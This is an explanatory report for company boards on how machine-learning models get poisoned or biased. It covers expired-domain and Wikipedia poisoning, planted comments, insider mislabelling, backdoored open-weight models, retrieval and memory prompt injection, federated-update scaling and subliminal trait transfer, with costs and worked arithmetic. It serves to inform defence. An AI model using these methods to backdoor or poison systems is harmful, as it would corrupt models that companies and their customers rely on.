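# Data Poisoning and Unintended Bias in AI Models as Risks for Company Boards

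## What are data poisoning, model poisoning and unintended bias?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately adds or alters training examples to change how the finished machine-learning model behaves. Model poisoning, in the strict sense, means tampering with the model itself. Unintended bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people, which its makers did not intend and which can arise without an attacker. A model with any of these faults can still score well on the tests its makers usually run.

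Poisoning and bias both concern company directors because a firm that uses a model is usually responsible for the results, even when the fault began with a supplier. A model also repeats the same fault across many cases, and the US standards body NIST warns in *AI Research* that AI can increase the speed and scale of harmful biases.

### How a model is made

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, unlike conventional software, which follows rules written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI, describes the neural networks behind today's systems as layers of connected nodes. Data passes from layer to layer, and when the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. Those strengths are the model's parameters, or weights.

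To build a large language model, the kind that powers a chatbot, developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, filter out harmful and duplicate material, and put the rest into a standard format. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, the model is trained by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The resulting base model contains a broad range of information but is not specialised for any particular task. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason many companies start from somebody else's model.

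Post-training adapts the base model for use. Developers fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as a collection of radiological images, and reward it for outputs that people prefer and penalise it for outputs they dislike. They alternate this with testing until the model meets their specification.

Developers then build the model into a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Many companies add a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches when it answers a question. After deploying the system to employees or customers, developers keep changing it. They fine-tune it on new data or connect it to more current databases, without repeating pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training, so a model that was sound at launch can pick up a fault later.

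Several organisations may help build one AI system. A bank's chatbot, for example, might depend on one firm's pretraining, another firm's fine-tuning and the bank's own documents. An attacker who cannot tamper with one of these may be able to tamper with another. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), anyone can post text on the web that developers may collect for pretraining, but poisoning the later stages requires access that ordinary web users lack.

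Predictive models, which sort or score things rather than write text, are built in fewer steps. A developer collects labelled examples, such as payments marked fraudulent or genuine, trains a model on them, tests it and deploys it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that predictive systems still dominated industrial applications, although chatbots get more of the attention.

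### NIST's definitions

That work by Vassilev and colleagues is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which the agency published in March 2025 under the number AI 100-2 E2025. It is voluntary guidance, and its purpose is a common vocabulary. The taxonomy treats poisoning as an adversarial attack at the training stage and divides it by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning the attacker controls part of the training data, and inserts new examples or modifies existing ones. In model poisoning the attacker controls the model and its parameters. (The glossary puts this slightly differently, as modifying the training process itself.)

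Data poisoning can affect every kind of machine learning, while model poisoning occurs mostly in federated learning and the supply chain. In federated learning, many participants, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their records. Each sends updates to the model's parameters, and a dishonest participant can send a malicious one. In the supply chain, developers commonly build on models made by third parties, and an attacker can publish a model with hidden behaviour already in it. A company that built on such a model could inspect every record in its own training set and find nothing wrong, because the hidden behaviour came with the model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the company may also be unable to audit the parameters the way programmers audit open-source code.

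Business documents often use these terms loosely. In a risk register or a supplier's brochure, "model poisoning" may mean corrupted data, a doctored model or both, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge notable differences in terminology between communities. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a supplier's assurance about its training data doesn't show whether anyone has since altered the model file.

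### What an attacker may want

The bluntest attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because the owner has to stop using a model that performs badly enough. In an early demonstration from 2008, researchers wrote spam messages containing long runs of words that appear in legitimate email. Once a spam filter had trained on these messages as spam, it associated everyday words with spam and began to block genuine mail. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the filter's algorithm and training data, which a real spammer might not. Such broad damage is also usually easy to detect, because it shows in standard measures such as accuracy and people complain about missing mail.

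Other attackers want a model that works well overall but fails on cases they choose, which NIST calls targeted poisoning. Imagine a bank that trains a fraud detector on past payments that staff have marked as fraudulent or genuine. An insider marks the fraudulent payments from one small cluster of accounts as genuine. The detector learns to let that pattern through but still catches other fraud. Vassilev and colleagues describe research that did much the same thing to whole subpopulations of a dataset by changing labels. The attack needed minimal knowledge of the model and a small number of poisoned examples, proportional to the size of the subpopulation. A test of overall accuracy would barely show the harm. If one payment in a thousand fits the pattern, a detector that gets every one of them wrong loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

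A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the images in a training set and changed the labels on those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later researchers did the same to facial recognition using physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings. An office door camera with such a backdoor could recognise staff correctly all year but mistake anyone wearing one style of sunglasses for the finance director. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the trigger in language models can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing. When triggered, the model might write insecure code or give an answer that it would otherwise refuse to give.

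A backdoor requires more of the attacker than other poisoning does, because someone must tamper with the training and someone must also present the trigger once the model is in use. But the attack is harder to detect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes the attacker's goal as high attack success when the trigger is present, with the model's behaviour and capabilities unchanged when it is absent. Researchers measure success by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the door camera sees 100 strangers in the chosen sunglasses and admits 95 of them as the finance director, the rate is 95%. A tester who does not know about the sunglasses will not measure this rate and will see only the accuracy on ordinary faces, which the attacker has tried to preserve.

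### Prompt injection and ordinary bad data

Under NIST's definition, poisoning happens while a model is learning. Prompt injection misleads a finished model through its input. A chatbot receives its operator's instructions and outside text (a user's question, a web page, an attached file) in a single stream, so someone who inserts an instruction into the outside text may override the operator's. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. The attacker may be the user, or a third party who plants the instruction in a document that the system reads later, in which case the user is often the victim. Prompt injection doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model gives its normal answers when the malicious text is absent.

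Attacks on retrieval stores are hard to place within this distinction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues produced backdoor behaviour without any training by adding a very small number of poisoned entries to a store. The survey classifies this as poisoning, while Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks through documents that a model reads at run time as indirect prompt injection. The useful difference for the system's owner is that deleting the bad entry from the store removes the cause, whereas deleting a bad record from a training set leaves the already trained parameters unchanged.

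The press sometimes uses the term "data poisoning" even more loosely. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* includes a Microsoft finding about "AI recommendation poisoning", in which companies hid prompts behind buttons that offered an AI summary, so that the reader's assistant would favour their brand. Microsoft found 50 such prompts, from 31 companies, in 60 days of email traffic. The prompts targeted the assistant's memory, so their effect could outlast a single conversation, but they did not alter any training data, and under NIST's definitions they belong with prompt injection.

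Data can also be bad without an attacker. Clerks mistype, sensors drift, and records go out of date. NIST's taxonomy excludes such flaws because it covers only adversarial causes. The distinction depends on intent, which the record does not show. A payment wrongly marked as genuine looks the same whether the clerk made a mistake or was bribed. Random mistakes scatter and partly cancel out, but unintended bias pushes errors in one direction, as an attacker's changes would, so the pattern of errors does not reliably reveal intent either.

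### Unintended bias

In statistics, bias is error that distorts a result systematically, whereas random error balances out on average. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) start from this definition in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, another NIST publication, but consider it too narrow for the risks of AI, which include harm to people whom a system treats worse because of the group they belong to. Such bias can arise without prejudice or discriminatory intent. In one of the paper's examples, systems that classify faces by gender frequently mistake young boys for girls, and misclassify women as men more often as the women get older.

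The word "unintended" is needed because some bias is deliberate and harmless. For example, an online shop may design its recommendations to favour what a customer has liked before. Planting a harmful bias on purpose would be a form of poisoning.

Unintended bias and data poisoning both reach the model through its data, though NIST has stressed that much bias also stems from human judgement and institutional habits. Both can go unnoticed in an accuracy test because the average hides the errors, as it did with the insider's payments at the bank. Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 applicants, 900 from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one. The model is right about 95% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller, which gives 920 correct answers, or 92%. A lender with a pass mark of 90% would approve the model, although it errs seven times as often on the smaller group.

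The problem is worse when the test answers come from the same records as the training examples. If past managers undervalued some applicants, a hiring model that copies their decisions will match the recorded answers and score as accurate. The corrupted fraud detector would also score well if the bank tested it on payments that the same insider had marked.

No adversary plants or conceals unintended bias, and it has no secret trigger, so a company that records group membership can often find it by calculating error rates for each group. This makes bias easier to look for than a backdoor, at least where the recorded answers are themselves fair. Keeping intruders away from the data does not prevent bias, however, because authentic records can contain unfair patterns.

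Work on one problem can also make the other worse. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do poorly on fairness and resistance to attack, while those optimised to resist attack may become less accurate and less fair to different groups. A company that hardens a model against tampering therefore has reason to recalculate the error rates for each group afterwards.

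## How does bad data get into a training pipeline?

An attacker can poison a company's AI system through the public web, the people who prepare the company's own data, user feedback, a downloaded model file, or the documents the finished system looks up. The table lists these routes in pipeline order.

| Route | Who could use it | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses that change hands | Anyone | An expired domain that a dataset still lists | Tens of dollars for a small share of some datasets |
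| Edits and comments on public pages | Anyone | An account or an open comment form | Mostly labour |
| Company records and labels | Staff, labelling contractors, data vendors | Permission to write or label records | Depends on the person |
| User feedback | Customers, or people posing as customers | Accounts whose feedback the company trains on | Mostly labour |
| Downloaded models | Anyone who can fine-tune and publish a model | A victim who installs the model | Under $100 for the alteration |
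| Retrieval stores and assistant memory | Anyone whose text the system reads | A way to get a document or message in | Often nothing |

### Web addresses that change hands

By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers on poisoning, most of which assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked how an outsider could do that, and found a weakness in the way people share very large datasets. A collection of billions of images is expensive to store and may raise privacy or copyright problems, so its maintainer often publishes only a list of the images' web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years later.

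Site owners rent their domain names for limited periods, and when an owner stops paying, somebody else can take over the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and a later downloader see different content at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions, which stay in the published list, but can pick domains whose images have useful captions. The attack doesn't require breaking into anything or knowing who will download the dataset.

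The team examined ten datasets released between 2010 and 2022. Three held photographs of faces, mostly of celebrities, and seven paired images with captions. All ten listed some images on expired domains, from 0.29% of the largest, LAION-2B-en, to 6.48% of the oldest, PubFig. At July 2023 prices, the team estimated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year. That share is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M.

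New datasets had the same problem. Collecting the image addresses for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded the older datasets, the team bought six domains from each, returned an error message instead of a picture, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

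The $60 estimate applies to the datasets as they were in 2023. Maintainers of six of them, including LAION-400M, have since published digital fingerprints of the images, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed. But the revised paper also covers three datasets released after its first version, and none had fingerprints. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each. A company that trains on such a dataset therefore has to ask whether that dataset has fingerprints.

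### Edits and comments on public pages

Other datasets come from copies of a live site, and Wikipedia is the best-known source. Its volunteers undo about half of all malicious edits within five minutes. But developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, and each copy preserves whatever a page contained at the time. In what Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, an attacker edits a page shortly before it is copied, so the bad text stays in the copy even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site.

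An attacker can get bad data into a training set by editing a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied, so that the copy is made before anyone reverts the edit. When researchers studied the process in 2022, Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, and they could estimate when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour. Roughly a third of reversions took longer than an hour. The researchers calculated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for the other language editions they studied was 8.2%, and some smaller editions were more exposed because their copying times were easier to predict.

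The team made no edits, so the 6.5% is a calculation. It also doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive accounts, which Carlini and colleagues expect would keep a real attacker well below that figure. But an attacker targeting one company or one medicine needs far fewer pages and could try the same page again before the next copy.

Wikipedia is a small part of the training data for current language models, making up 0.067% of the documents in one recent open training set, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instead studied reader comments, which let people put text on thousands of sites they don't own, to find out how many would get into a training set.

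Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the stored pages with planted ones and ran the usual processing. The tool that extracts plain text kept 72% of the planted comments, and the filters that discard poor or non-English pages let through 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.13%, so about one page in 750 could carry a planted comment into the training data.

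The attack is still workable despite that low yield, because software can post comments automatically. In the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 poisoned pages were enough to create a backdoor. An attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the final set. Automated advertisements did not work, because their text never appeared in the archived pages.

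Graf and colleagues worked on stored pages to avoid harming real sites, so they did not test the spam protection live sites may have. They used the filters of a single open dataset, and commercial developers may filter more strictly or collect different pages. They also found that the planted preferences faded a good deal after post-training, especially in the larger of their small models.

Volunteers who follow a website's rules can also influence a model through its training data. Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, has made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles, adding sourced material about animal welfare to pages on supermarkets, restaurants and politicians. The edits follow Wikipedia's rules. In *Small edits, large models* (2026), Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, one of whom belongs to the group, fine-tuned a small language model on the edited passages mixed with an equal number of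 unrelated ones. In all five runs, the ten passages with the most influence on the model's answers about animal welfare were the group's. On general questions about the same companies and people, the group's passages were no more influential than expected by chance.

Half of that training set came from the campaign, whereas in real pretraining the edits would be a tiny fraction of billions of documents. The experiment also measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot would tell a customer. Still, it shows that the material can teach a model to connect a named company with a particular criticism, and a competitor or public relations firm could try the same thing with less regard for the rules. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes artists with a different motive, who use tools such as Nightshade to alter their pictures almost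 invisibly before posting them, so that AI systems that take the pictures will learn badly from them.

### People with access to company data

Most companies fine-tune a model, or train a predictive one, on records that their own staff and suppliers produce. Outsiders usually can't reach those records, but employees who correct entries in the customer database can, as can contractors whose workers label the examples and vendors who sell ready-made datasets.

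According to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), tampering with post-training data allows stronger attacks than posting text on the web but is less practical. Developers often check post-training data by hand, whereas nobody can read through a pretraining set. That reasoning fits large AI developers better than it fits a mid-sized insurer that trains on an exported table of old claims. TechRadar makes a similar point about hospitals and banks, whose systems often rely on narrower datasets and fewer security checks.

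A labeller may be able to poison a dataset without adding or altering any records. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) deals with backdoors that an attacker plants by changing only the labels. The bank insider who marked fraudulent payments as genuine also changed only labels, but aimed to create a blind spot with no trigger.

Each contributor to a small dataset also supplies a large share of it. Suppose a company hires a contractor to label 20,000 complaints, and one worker labels 1,000 of them. That worker controls 5% of the training data, which is 500 times the share that $60 would have bought in LAION-400M. An attacker would have to pay whatever it takes to recruit the worker, and a worker with a grievance may do it for nothing. Digital fingerprints offer little help, since they confirm only that a file hasn't changed since somebody approved it. Carlini and colleagues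 acknowledge that their proposed defences assume the people who maintain a dataset are honest.

### User feedback

Some systems keep learning from the people who use them. An email filter may retrain on messages that users report as spam, and a chatbot's developer may use customers' ratings of its answers in later training. In both cases, people outside the company label some of the training data.

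An online marketplace might use a model to remove fake reviews and retrain it each month on reviews that shoppers have flagged. A seller could open a few dozen accounts and flag a rival's genuine reviews. If the marketplace doesn't check the flags, the model learns to treat praise for the rival's products as suspicious, and it will keep removing such reviews after the seller stops flagging them.

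The seller needed only ordinary accounts and some patience. The damage depends on the company's choices, mainly whether it trains on raw feedback and how much weight it gives new accounts. A company that uses ratings only to produce a monthly satisfaction score is not exposed in this way, but it would be if a data team later used those ratings for fine-tuning.

### Downloaded models

Anyone can publish a model on a public hub such as Hugging Face, where companies look for open-weight models to build on. In 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security demonstrated the risk with PoisonGPT, an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Its engineers edited the model's parameters so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved much as before. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. GPT-J-6B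 was weak by today's standards, but the demonstration covered both steps of such an attack, altering the model and passing it off as the original.

Altering a model no longer requires specialised editing. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, altered one by fine-tuning it. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which relays a report in The Register, she first trained the model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when the user had told it not to. With ten poisoned examples, she then made it reliably write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on somebody else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

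Digital Trends does not name the model or give a success rate, so the figure of ten examples is hard to compare with controlled experiments. The article also calls the result a backdoor without mentioning a trigger. A model that writes unsafe code for everyone would be easier to catch than one that does so only when triggered.

Other security firms have reported costs in the same range. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one person altered models on a single graphics processor, taking between 14 minutes and a few hours for each. The models inserted malicious code whenever someone asked for a change to Linux's core software, but behaved normally on every other task the person tested. A researcher at Origin altered a very small model on a desktop computer using about 200 examples. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports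 that ProjectDiscovery altered a model with 7 billion parameters for under $50. All of these firms have a commercial interest in the danger, and these are demonstrations rather than controlled studies. Their cost figures are believable, though, because the method is ordinary fine-tuning, which thousands of companies do every week.

Those prices exclude distribution, which may well be the harder part. An attacker has to publish under a misleading name, take over a trusted publisher's account, or offer a free model useful enough that people choose it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a post from Paxton-Fear's employer, states that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. That is less reassuring for companies that download a little-known variant, such as one a stranger has tuned for legal or medical text.

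A downloaded model can also do harm through the software that comes with it. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* distinguishes the risk of malware in a model's code or file format from the risk of giving data to whoever hosts the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines hubs where loading a model can run code its publisher wrote. A virus scanner may catch malicious code, but it won't find a backdoor in the parameters, which are only numbers. A supplier who reports that a model file is "clean" may have checked only for malware.

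### Retrieval stores and assistant memory

The last route opens after training. An attacker who wants to change an answer that draws on a retrieval store has to add a passage similar enough to the expected question for the system's search to select it. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so even a perfect check of the model would not detect the attack.

The access an attacker needs depends on what feeds the store. If it holds only policies that the legal department has approved, the attacker needs an employee's permissions. Many companies also connect shared folders, supplier documents, support tickets and the open web, which lets a customer add text to the store by attaching a file to a complaint. The planted passage may contain instructions or a false fact, such as a changed bank account number for a supplier. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* mentions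 an experiment in which malicious instructions in outside content made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account.

Assistant memory is a similar but smaller route. Some assistants save notes about a user, such as a preferred airline, and read them again in later conversations. The prompts that Microsoft found behind summary buttons used this route and required only a click from the user.

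Deleting the bad passage or note may not be enough if the company has already reused the assistant's answers. For example, if it fine-tunes next year's model on transcripts of this year's assistant, the new model may learn the false account number from answers that repeated it.

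## How can a few bad examples change what a model learns?

An attacker's bad examples usually make up a small share of the training data. How much they change the model depends largely on how much legitimate data it has about the same thing. A spam filter that counts words is a clear example because anyone can check its arithmetic.

### A spam filter that weighs words

The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, a simple, long-established kind of predictive model. Suppose its developer trains it on 1,000 spam mails and 1,000 legitimate ones. For each word, the filter compares the share of spam containing it with the share of legitimate mail containing it. If "prize" appears in 40 of the spam mails (4%) and 2 of the legitimate ones (0.2%), it is 20 times as common in spam.

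To judge a new email, the filter multiplies the ratios of the words in it. If an email contains "prize", with a ratio of 20, and two other words with ratios of 3 and 0.5, the odds that it is spam are 20 × 3 × 0.5 = 30 to 1. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, although some words tend to appear together.

Suppose the sender gets 98 spam mails containing "prize" into the training set marked as legitimate, perhaps by reporting them as "not spam" from accounts the sender controls. The legitimate pile grows to 1,098 mails, of which 100 contain the word, or 9.1%. The share in spam is still 4%. The ratio falls to about 0.44, so the filter now treats the word as evidence that a mail is legitimate. The mail that scored 30 now scores about 0.66, so the filter delivers it.

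Those 98 mails are almost 5% of the training set, which is a lot to slip in unnoticed. The sender needs far fewer to exploit a word that never appears in the original mail, such as an invented product name. The word's share of both piles is then zero, and the filter can't divide zero by zero, so developers commonly use add-one smoothing, which counts one extra mail with the word and one without it in each pile. Before the attack, the invented word has a share of 1/1,002 in both piles and no effect on the score. After the sender adds 9 spam mails containing it, marked as legitimate, its share of legitimate mail is 10/1,011, while its share of spam is still 1/1,002. The filter's estimate of how often the word appears is now about 10 times higher for legitimate mail than for spam.

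The two words behave very differently when the developer collects ten times as much clean data.

| Word | Clean mails of each kind | Clean spam with the word | Clean legitimate mail with the word | Mislabelled mails added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 1,000 | 40 | 2 | 98 | 2.3 times likelier in legitimate mail |
| "prize" | 10,000 | 400 | 20 | 980 | 2.3 times likelier in legitimate mail |
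| Invented word | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | About 10 times likelier in legitimate mail |
| Invented word | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | About 10 times likelier in legitimate mail |

Smoothing would barely change the figures for "prize". To reverse what the model learns about that word, the sender has to outweigh the honest evidence, which grows with the dataset. But there is no honest evidence about the invented word, however much clean mail the developer adds. The poisoning rate in the last row is only 0.045%, a tenth of the rate in the row above, and the attack works just as well. A developer who considers up to 0.1% bad data safe would therefore miss this attack.

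One invented word may not be enough to get a mail that looks very much like spam past the filter. It would cut a score of 30 to about 3, and the filter would still block the mail. But the same 9 mails can carry two invented words. The filter treats them as separate evidence, so using both would cut the score to about 0.3.

This arithmetic illustrates why an attacker needs few examples to plant a rare trigger in a naive Bayes filter, but it doesn't prove that the same is true of language models. The filter keeps a separate tally for every word, so mail that doesn't contain the invented word can't change that word's tally. A language model reads words in context and stores everything it learns in shared parameters, which later training may partly overwrite. Only experiments on language models can establish how many examples an attacker needs to poison one.

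### Poison with correct labels

Someone reading a spam email labeled as legitimate would see that the label is wrong. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which every example the attacker modifies has the label a human would give it. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, such examples pass inspections that would immediately expose a changed label.

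One way to change what a model learns with a few bad examples is to exploit the difference between how people and models process pictures. An image classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer of the network uses these numbers to draw a boundary between the classes. Two pictures can look quite different to a person but have nearly the same features.

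Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made a classifier mistake one chosen picture, say of a fish, for a dog. They used software to adjust the pixels of a dog picture so that its features came close to those of the fish while the picture itself stayed close to the original. The result still looks like a dog, so an honest labeller marks it "dog". In training, the model shifts the boundary between the two classes to put this picture on the dog side. Because the fish has almost the same features, it ends up on the dog side too. The attacker never has to alter the picture of the fish, so there is no trigger to spot.

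The researchers tested this on a network that someone else had already trained, retraining only its last layer on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target picture and one poisoned picture added to the training data. The model misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Its accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, a drop few testers would investigate.

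That perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 pictures, so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success. They also assumed that the attacker knew the network's parameters, though not the rest of the training data. This assumption is plausible when a company builds on a well-known public model, but much less so when it trains its own.

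The attack was much harder when the researchers retrained all the layers. They tried to make a small network mistake an aeroplane for a frog. The network adjusted its early layers until the features of the poisoned frog looked like those of other frogs again, and it still classified the aeroplane correctly. With about 50 poisoned pictures and a further refinement, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) also reports that the attack fails when training updates the layers that compute the features, because this separates the two pictures.

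Retraining the whole model is not a dependable defence, though, because other clean-label methods don't need the features to match. In one comparison, *MetaPoison* (2020) reports 100% attack success with about 25 poisoned pictures among 50,000 (0.05%), although this was also when fine-tuning an already trained model. Backdoors can have clean labels as well. According to *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models that combine images and text, these are generally weaker than backdoors that rely on wrong labels, but harder to notice.

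Clean-label poisoning suits an attacker who can't control the labels. Someone who buys an expired domain, for instance, can't change the dataset's published captions but can supply pictures that fit them. Shafahi and colleagues describe a retailer that wants a competitor's mail to land in the spam folder. The retailer could email people inside an organisation, who would correctly label the messages as spam. An audit that samples records and checks each label would find nothing wrong.

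### One participant among a hundred

In federated learning, a dishonest participant can skip the examples altogether and make up the update it sends. A coordinator averages the updates from all participants and applies the result to the shared model. With n participants, where u₁ is the first participant's update, the calculation is:

new parameters = old parameters + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

Suppose 100 hospitals each propose a change to one model parameter, and the parameter changes by the average of their proposals. Ninety-nine honest hospitals propose raising it by 0.1, and a dishonest one wants to lower it by 0.5. If the dishonest hospital proposes −0.5, the proposals add up to 9.4 and the parameter rises by 0.094, so that hospital has almost no influence. But averaging doesn't limit what a hospital can send. If the dishonest hospital sends −59.9 instead, the proposals add up to −50 and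 the parameter falls by 0.5.

The dishonest hospital doesn't need to know exactly what the others will send. Late in training, honest updates are close to zero because the model has almost stopped changing, so the hospital can multiply the change it wants by 100. Many systems give more weight to participants with more records, so a hospital can also gain influence by exaggerating how many records it has.

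The usual remedy is to limit the size of each update. If an update exceeds the limit, the coordinator shrinks it to fit before averaging. With a limit of 0.2 in the example, the −59.9 becomes −0.2, the updates add up to 9.7, and the parameter rises by 0.097 instead of 0.1. (In practice the limit applies to the overall size of an update across all parameters.)

The limit weakens the attack but does not stop it. If one organisation secretly controls 34 of the 100 participants, and each sends −0.2, the updates add up to −0.2 and the parameter no longer rises. The coordinator therefore also needs to know who the participants are. Over many rounds, an attacker may succeed with just one participant by choosing a parameter that the honest ones leave alone. An update of −0.2 lowers such a parameter by only 0.002 in each round, but after 500 rounds the total is −1. The invented word is vulnerable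 in the same way, since the honest participants have no evidence about it. In a real model, honest participants leave few parameters alone, and their training may undo part of the damage.

A low limit on the size of updates also hurts honest participants. A hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's may send unusually large updates for good reason, and shrinking them means the shared model learns less about those patients. The coordinator can't read the hospital's records to check whether a large update is legitimate, because the arrangement is meant to keep those records private.

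Some participants may send updates of ordinary size that were computed from poisoned records. Limiting the size of updates offers little protection against these, because their content does the harm. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) reports that in a clean-label attack on a federated system, accuracy on ordinary data stayed nearly constant as the number of compromised participants rose.

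### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Each attack so far has relied on data or updates with some connection to the harm, even if only a computer could detect it. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

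A likely explanation involves the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that represents what the model is working on as it processes text. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal shifts this state in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the model favour the animal and also slightly changes the numbers in its output. A student model that learns to produce the same output acquires a similar shift, and with it the preference. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of the preference.

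This account also explains why the teacher and student generally need to share a base model. Different models represent ideas differently, so the same numbers don't have the same effect on a student built on another base. Cloud and colleagues found, for example, that a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Two companies can easily share a base model by accident, because many build on the same few open-weight models. A firm that buys synthetic training data may not know that its supplier generated the data with an altered copy of the model the firm plans to fine-tune.

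Demonstrations of subliminal learning, however, usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). It also doesn't work reliably. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried the ordinary method on four small open models and obtained a meaningful transfer in only one. Transfer improved in all four when they built the bias directly into the teacher model's internal state instead of giving it an instruction.

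Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the way the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a popular, low-cost kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. Feng and colleagues later repeated the comparison with more data, choosing the best training speed for each size of add-on. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest add-on. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. The later study has better evidence on this point because it reproduced the earlier result and showed what had caused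 it. A dataset that looks harmless in one company's test can therefore change a model that another company trains differently.

More reassuringly, Nief and colleagues found that a trait learned this way can weaken when the model's opening instruction is removed. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, always with the same standard opening instruction. About 50% of the student's answers mentioned wolves when they tested it with that instruction. Without it, the figure fell to 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%. Companies usually write their own opening instructions for a chatbot, which could weaken an unwanted trait, but they shouldn't count on it.

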